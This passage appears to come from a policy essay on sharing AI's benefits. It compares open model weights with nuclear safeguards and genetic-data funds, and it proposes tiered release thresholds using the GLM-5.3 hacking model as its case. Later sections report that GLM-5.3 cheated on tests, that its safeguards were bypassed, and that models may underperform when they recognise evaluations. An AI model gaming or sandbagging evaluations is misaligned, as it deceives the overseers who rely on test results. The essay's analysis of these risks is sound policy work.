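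Even the NPT's safeguards leave a gap. In 1968 a US State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The country would have to give three months' notice before withdrawing, though. If an AI treaty's main benefit is already public, members keep that benefit even if they leave.

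### The dispute over free genetic data

The Convention on Biological Diversity, agreed in 1992, recognises that countries have rights over their genetic resources, such as plants and microbes. A 2010 agreement under it, the Nagoya Protocol, sets out how a foreign company should get permission to use a sample and agree to share the benefits. But scientists can now publish an organism's genetic sequence, which diplomats call digital sequence information (DSI), in a free database. A company that needs only the sequence may never ask for a sample, and so may never agree to share the benefits.

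A genetic sequence can be very valuable on its own. In January 2020 researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus, and the American company Moderna used it to design a vaccine without waiting for a sample. Open data prevented a delay in which more people would have died. But many poorer countries then waited far longer than rich ones for doses.

Many scientists argued that open databases are themselves a way to share benefits. A researcher in Nairobi can use the same data as one in Boston, without paying or asking permission. A single study may also compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and requiring a separate contract for each would make ordinary research nearly impossible.

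Many developing countries replied that free data let companies avoid payments they would have owed for a physical sample. The researcher in Nairobi has the same file as a drug company but lacks its laboratories and its money for clinical trials. In *Why digital genetic data debate matters to India’s farmers and researchers*, John and Chandrashekar (2026) interview a critic from the Third World Network, a campaign group, about the stakes for Indian farmers, Indigenous communities and access to medicines.

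This is very close to the argument about open weights, but there is an important difference in who supplied what. Poorer countries hold much of the world's biodiversity, so they were asking for a share of profits from something they had supplied. A country that asks for chips to run a Chinese model has a weaker claim of this kind, but it still has some claim because developers trained their models on writing from all over the world.

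### What the Cali Fund has collected

In November 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, the Convention's members agreed, as a compromise, to keep the data open and ask companies that profit from them to pay into a new Cali Fund. The suggested contribution is 1% of a company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue. At least half the money should go to the needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest to developing countries and economies in transition.

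Planners had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year for the fund. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that it had received $7,085 by 20 October 2026, about 20 months after it opened. Three small European companies had given $5,000, $1,085 and $1,000. Companies with combined revenue of about $7 million would owe that total at a rate of 0.1%. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that the fund held $997 at the end of 2025, after $7 of interest and a $10 administration fee, and had paid nothing out.

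Payment into the fund is voluntary, and companies that pay put themselves at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. An adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP (via The Straits Times) that no country had, or was discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money and whether governments will accept its certificates as proof of payment. The drug industry's federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data.

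Ministers discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. According to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, one open question was whether a company should pay on its total revenue or only on revenue from products that use the data. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme. The draft would allow early payouts only if the fund reached $150 million. Three companies with $50 billion in revenue each could provide that in one year by paying the 0.1% rate.

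Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at Yerevan, but none of these texts forces a company to pay. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) says the conference brought announcements of nearly $2 billion in other biodiversity funding, so a general lack of money isn't the explanation. The Convention's members have thus rejected the idea that open data are enough, but so far no one has received much else.

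### How model weights differ from reactors and gene sequences

| | Reactors and fuel | Gene sequences | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Slow and expensive | Almost free | Almost free |
| **What users still need** | Trained staff, a power grid and more fuel | A laboratory and, for medicines, money for trials | Chips, electricity and staff |
| **Main danger** | A state makes weapons material | Misuse of a few dangerous sequences, mainly from pathogens | Anyone can misuse a capable model |
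| **What inspectors can check** | Amounts of uranium and plutonium | Sales of finished products | Chips and hosting companies, but not private copies |
| **How quickly it goes out of date** | Over decades | Hardly at all | Often within a year |

Weights are as easy to copy as a gene sequence, but a scientist has to interpret a sequence, whereas a model can translate a leaflet or write attack code as soon as someone runs it. In that respect weights are more like equipment, and a leading state that releases them could fairly say it has given more than information.

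Open-weight models lose their value faster than genetic data. The coronavirus sequence from 2020 is still accurate, but few people would choose an AI model from 2020 today, so a single release can't satisfy a right to AI for long.

### Whether an earlier release would count

Much would depend on the treaty's wording. If members promised only to share information about AI, a state whose companies had published strong models, with their code and technical reports, could claim to have fulfilled much of that promise, but not all of it if those companies had kept the training data and methods secret.

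If the treaty copied Article IV, releasing the weights would leave much more of the duty unfulfilled. "Equipment" would naturally include chips. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 would still need engineers and a server that costs about $45,000 a month to run, on the earlier assumptions. A duty to "facilitate" exchange would also continue after the treaty came into force, so a model released in 2026 would be little evidence of whether a state was complying in 2030.

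The words "in a position to do so" would let suppliers argue for giving less. China could say that it has too few chips to give away, and point to the 5,000 training places it has promised developing countries. Those places would be better evidence of compliance than open weights, because China has to keep paying for them. The US has more chips but might cite security concerns. To avoid these arguments, a treaty could set amounts, such as a number of chip-hours a year for each low-income member.

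Treating a gift to everyone as something owed to one country raises a further difficulty. Suppose a town promises a farmer drinking water in return for a strip of his land, then tells him to use the public fountain it built last year. He would rightly feel cheated, because he could have used the fountain and kept the land. But if the town owes him water only because it owes water to all its residents, the fountain may be enough, provided he can reach it.

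Likewise, a country that accepts inspections in return for AI gets nothing extra from a model that countries outside the treaty can also download, so the leading state would have given nothing in return for the inspections. But if people have a claim to AI's benefits regardless of any bargain, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, a free release can fulfil part of the duty to share, at least towards the people who can use the model.

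A leading state could fairly reply that if earlier releases earn no credit, governments have a reason to make companies hold models back until a treaty is signed, and poorer countries would go without those models in the meantime. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change dealt with a similar problem by letting rich countries count certain emissions cuts in developing countries from 2000 onwards, even though the protocol only took effect in 2005.

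An AI treaty could similarly reduce the credit for a model as it ages. If the credit halved every year, a model released three years before the treaty would count for an eighth as much as a new one. This would reward early release without letting a state rely on an old release for long.

It is also unclear who should get credit for an open-weight release. Alibaba and Moonshot, not the Chinese government, published their models. A government could argue that it facilitated a release by allowing it, but if that is all it did, it can hardly promise another. A recipient would want the government to promise something it controls, such as money, training or export licences for chips.

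Chips would also be easier to place under safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A treaty could therefore leave most weights unrestricted, as the NPT leaves most information, and require inspections for large deliveries of chips.

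### Whether a levy could accompany open weights

A fund like the Cali Fund could pay for the hardware and training. Companies that earn large sums from AI could pay a small share into it for poorer countries, while everyone kept the right to download open models. A levy in national law would not change a model's licence, so it could apply even to models under MIT or Apache terms. Kimi K3 is free to download, but its licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A charge on big users can therefore coexist with free downloads, although in this case the money goes to the developer.

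If companies that host AI models earned a combined $50 billion a year (an invented figure), a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $50 million, enough to run about 90 servers like the ministry's for a year. A voluntary levy that fell as far short of expectations as the Cali Fund has would raise about $210, enough to run one server for less than four hours.

So the law would have to make companies pay. A levy in one country alone might drive hosting companies elsewhere, which is a good reason to put it in a treaty. Governments could start more gently by buying AI services only from companies that hold a certificate of payment. That would give companies a reason to want the certificates, something the Cali Fund has not done.

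The levy should probably cover closed models as well. A charge only on companies that use open weights would push some of them towards closed models, and it would face the Cali Fund's problem of tracing what went into each product. A company can fine-tune Qwen, combine it with two other models and sell the result under its own name. A charge on all AI revenue above a threshold would not require this tracing. Revenue is also a better basis than profit while many AI companies are losing money, because a levy on profit would collect nothing from them.

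Developers that publish their models could argue that they should pay less than others because they have already given something away. A discount for open release seems reasonable if the model is safe to publish, but it should not cover the whole payment, or the fund would again have no money for the clinics that can't run the model.

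## GLM-5.3 and the proposals to open weights only below a capability threshold

The nuclear treaty leaves most information free and restricts what would help someone build a bomb. Tiered release would treat AI models similarly. Developers could publish weights freely for models below a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. Above it, they would restrict access or withhold the model. The Chinese company Z.ai tried a mild version of this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, then helped write a framework for other developers.

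### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to its documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, the company had trained the model to find security flaws, and this ability grew faster than expected. The model also began to plan whole attacks instead of just spotting single flaws. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, so all of the improvement came from later training.

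Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai later said that wider access and an API followed, and that the full weights came last. Kylon's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 for coding and cyber defense* reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from the start, so the stages overlapped somewhat. Only the vetted partners got the most sensitive attack features, eWeek reports. Z.ai released the weights three days early, on about 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

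The table shows why Z.ai was worried. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code, and the other two measure how well it can turn flaws into working attacks. The scores come from the documentation and from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
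| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

Two weeks was very little time for defenders. Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in other people's software, of which the company had disclosed 53 by the time of the announcement and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Secrecy gives maintainers time to write fixes, but it works less well once anyone can download the same model and use it to search the same code.

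Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The licence is nearly the same as the MIT licence, but it requires companies that host models and have more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai.

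By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But that was only six weeks after the release, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. In November his organisation and Z.ai published guidance for developers of the most capable open models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). They ask developers to judge four things together:

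- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and who oversees them;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from a careless engineer to a well-funded criminal group;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards or retrained it;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

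The environment, threats and capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when releasing it would create more risk than the society can absorb. There is no formula for this, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The answer puts a model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough to publish, even allowing for the versions that other people will make from it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers access, for instance by hosting the model while deciding whether to release the weights. A model in the red zone stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. If a developer learns only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can't withdraw the model, and hosting sites and defenders have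 to deal with the consequences.

Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models, so the same abilities might be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in a downloadable one. A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, so it can judge the model as customers will use it. Publishing the weights removes these controls, and the company then has to judge the most harmful version that a skilled, well-funded group could make. Such a group may need only a few training examples to undo the model's refusals, and it can then share the altered copy with unskilled people.

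Differences in resilience make the decision harder still, since Tse and colleagues accept that one model can be below the threshold in one society and above it in another. Singapore might cope with a model that would cause serious damage in a country where nobody records cyberattacks. But a developer can't publish the weights in Singapore alone, and the framework doesn't specify which society the developer should consider, so a developer in Beijing may well think of China first.

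### Proposals for tiers in China

Some Chinese scholars want the state to make these decisions. Cheung and Wang describe three tiers that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file information with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed or be shared only within a strictly controlled group.

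Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone make parts of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second category would have barred the release of GLM-5.3 and probably most good programming models, because programmers also need to find flaws in order to fix them. A workable list would need to specify how much help a model can provide before its release is barred.

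China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July that Cheung and Wang cite. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

None of this had become law by mid-August. In November, Tse and colleagues still cited a Chinese standards committee's guidance, which asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users about risks. They cited no Chinese statute that sets tiers for releases, so the three tiers and the list were most likely still proposals in early December.

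If China adopted these proposals, recipients would lose some free models without necessarily getting anything in return. Chen's tiers protect Chinese national security, and the published outline doesn't give Kenya a vote or another way to use a model that stays in China.

### How an international version could work

An international scheme could add that missing part. It would let most models out freely and use the few dangerous ones as the basis of a bargain. It might work like this:

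1. A developer that wants to publish a model near the frontier first gives the weights to a joint team from several countries' AI testing institutes. The team strips out the safeguards, retrains the model to find the worst it can do, and reports within a month.
2. A council of member states sets the line in advance, as a level of dangerous ability on several tests. Half of its members come from states that develop frontier models and half from recipient states, and any change needs a majority in each half.
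3. If the model is below the line, the developer may publish it for everyone, including people in countries outside the scheme.
4. If it is above the line, the developer may host it but not publish it. Members that agree to keep logs and check users get access for their hospitals, ministries and security teams at a capped price. They also get help with installing urgent fixes.
5. The council reviews each withheld model every six months. It lets the developer publish once defences have improved enough, or once another public model can do the same things.

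The developers' own governments would have to enforce this by law, so the scheme needs China to take part, since most of the leading open laboratories are there. It also needs money for step 4, which a levy on AI companies could provide.

A tiered scheme restores some of the supplier's leverage, because nobody can download the models above the capability threshold. It is also fairer than withholding models just to have something to trade, because a health ministry, for example, can refuse the supplier's terms and still use every model that is safe to publish.

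#### GLM-5.3 under such a scheme

If the council had set the hacking threshold at 45% on ExploitBench, a figure invented here for illustration, it would have allowed the open-weight release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3.

Z.ai would have handed over the weights on 14 August. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release, so a report on GLM-5.3 by 5 September seems realistic. That report would have put the model above the capability threshold. Z.ai could have kept selling hosted access, and members' security teams could have used the model to look for flaws in their own systems, but the weights would have stayed in China until a review.

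How long they stayed there would depend on how fast members installed fixes. Suppose fixes exist for the flaws the model can exploit, and that a country takes m months on average to install one. If each remaining computer has the same chance of an update every month, the share still exposed after t months is

e^(−t/m),

and the country reaches 90% protection after about 2.3 × m months.

| Average wait for a fix | Protected after Z.ai's two weeks | Time to 90% protection |
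|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 2.3 months |
| 2 months | 22% | 4.6 months |
| 6 months | 8% | 14 months |

If the council waited for 90% protection in a country with a six-month average, nobody would get the weights until about November 2027. Singapore would lose more than a year's use of a model it could safely have had. If the council used Singapore's timetable instead, most computers in the slower country would still be exposed when the weights came out.

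A better option than picking one of these countries is for the scheme to pay for staff to cut the slower country's average wait to two months. The council could then open the weights in late January 2027, about nine months earlier. Singapore would gain from helping its poorer partners, and so would Z.ai. The main advantage of setting the line by resilience is that it gives richer members a selfish reason to pay for other people's security.

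Developers outside the scheme could also undermine it. UK AISI found only a short lag between open and closed models at hacking, so another developer would probably have matched GLM-5.3 well before November 2027. If that developer was outside the scheme, it could publish its model, and withholding GLM-5.3 would then protect nobody. GLM-5.3 is already public, so a scheme that started in 2027 would have to set its threshold somewhere above that model's capabilities.

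### Whether testers can find the line

Where a model falls relative to a capability threshold depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 scores higher than both closed models in the table on CyberGym, but more than 20 points lower than them on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 score nearly the same on CyberGym, although Mythos 5 completed more than six times as many tasks on ExploitGym. A council that relied on CyberGym would have had to treat all five models as about equally dangerous.

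A good test can also produce misleading scores. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated to get some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), which could make a model look more capable than it is. A score that is too low is more dangerous. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model could do worse in the test than in real use.

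These problems are reasons to use several tests and a safety margin, but measurement is still possible. Z.ai scored Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench, and CAISI scored it at 32%. If a Chinese company and an American government agency can get nearly the same result separately, a joint team could probably agree on most scores.

It would be much harder to agree on how capable a published model could become with further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, so it would easily have passed under a 45% limit. Two months later, Z.ai had more than doubled that score by training the same base further. Other laboratories with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and good training tasks could presumably have done something similar. The framework recommends that testers judge the most harmful version a well-funded group could make, and by that standard GLM-5.2 may already have been over the limit.

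Testers could deal with this by doing some of that training themselves, but Z.ai's own engineers didn't foresee how well it would work, and a team with a month and a limited budget is unlikely to do better. The practical answer is to set the threshold well below the level that worries people, although this would hold back some models that would have done no harm.

### Small releases that add up

Developers often defend a release on the grounds that it adds little to what people can already download. That is a reasonable test for one model, but a series of models can each pass it while their capabilities climb to a dangerous level. Suppose the rule allows any open model that scores at most 10 points more than the best existing one. Starting from GLM-5.2's 24.4%, four releases that each add 8 points would reach 56.4%, slightly above GLM-5.3, without breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 45% would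 block the third release, which would score 48.4%.

Tse and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to review the whole trend periodically. But they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, and that frontier keeps advancing. In a year or two, a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 may be well below it, while a ministry that has not updated its computers will be just as easy to attack. A model's distance from the frontier is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs, and the state of members' defences would be a better one.

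A fixed threshold can't last forever either. Once a model above it is public, each further model of similar capability does little extra harm, and the council would gain little by banning it. That gives developers a reason to publish first, before the rules take effect. Governments could reduce this incentive by agreeing on a date in advance and treating any later breach as a reason to exclude a company from public contracts.

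### Whether the line would protect today's leaders

A capability threshold for open weights would benefit companies that sell closed models, because they would be the only suppliers above it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A company could exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model to block that competitor and still sound responsible. Most of the states that run the best testing institutes also have the best laboratories.

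Restrictions can also leave defenders without help. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run strong open models unobserved while defenders can't use the best closed model. A scheme that only restricted publication would make this worse, so the promise to give members' security teams access matters as much as the ban.

Some of the other risks are manageable. Closed models could go through the same tests, and their developers could lose the right to sell a model if its safeguards failed. Each restriction could also expire after six months unless both halves of the council voted to renew it. A company that benefited from a restriction would then have to keep arguing for it, rather than wait for critics to give up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits on GLM-5.3 were temporary from the start, whereas OpenAI and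 Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

### Whether poorer states would get only older models

Under a tiered scheme, the newest models that a poor country can run for itself would often be out of date. If open models already trail closed ones by four to seven months and the council adds another six, the gap grows to 10 to 13 months. Hosted access would partly fill this gap, but a supplier's government could cut it off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

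Many users would hardly notice a capability threshold, because a clinic or a small ministry would rarely choose a model as large as GLM-5.3. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size and has an MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model, according to noze. If smaller models stay below the threshold, most users in poorer countries would lose very little, though programmers and security teams would lose more.

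Developers might also learn to remove a model's dangerous capabilities and publish the rest. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable protections, and studies have found that it didn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering could work well for biological weapons, since a Swahili health assistant can be useful without information on how to make them. It looks less promising for hacking, because the skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

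People accept a delay more easily when they have had a say in it. Recipient states would not all vote the same way. A country with many software companies might want weights early, while one that has just lost its tax records to hackers might want them held back. With half the council's seats, recipient states could block a threshold that was too strict or too loose, and could ask for tests in Hausa or Amharic that developers would otherwise skip.

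But a seat is little use to a government that can't judge the test results, and a supplier could offer cheap chips in return for a vote. Recipients would do better to share a technical team that works for them and publishes its advice before each vote. Citizens could then see when their government had voted against that advice.
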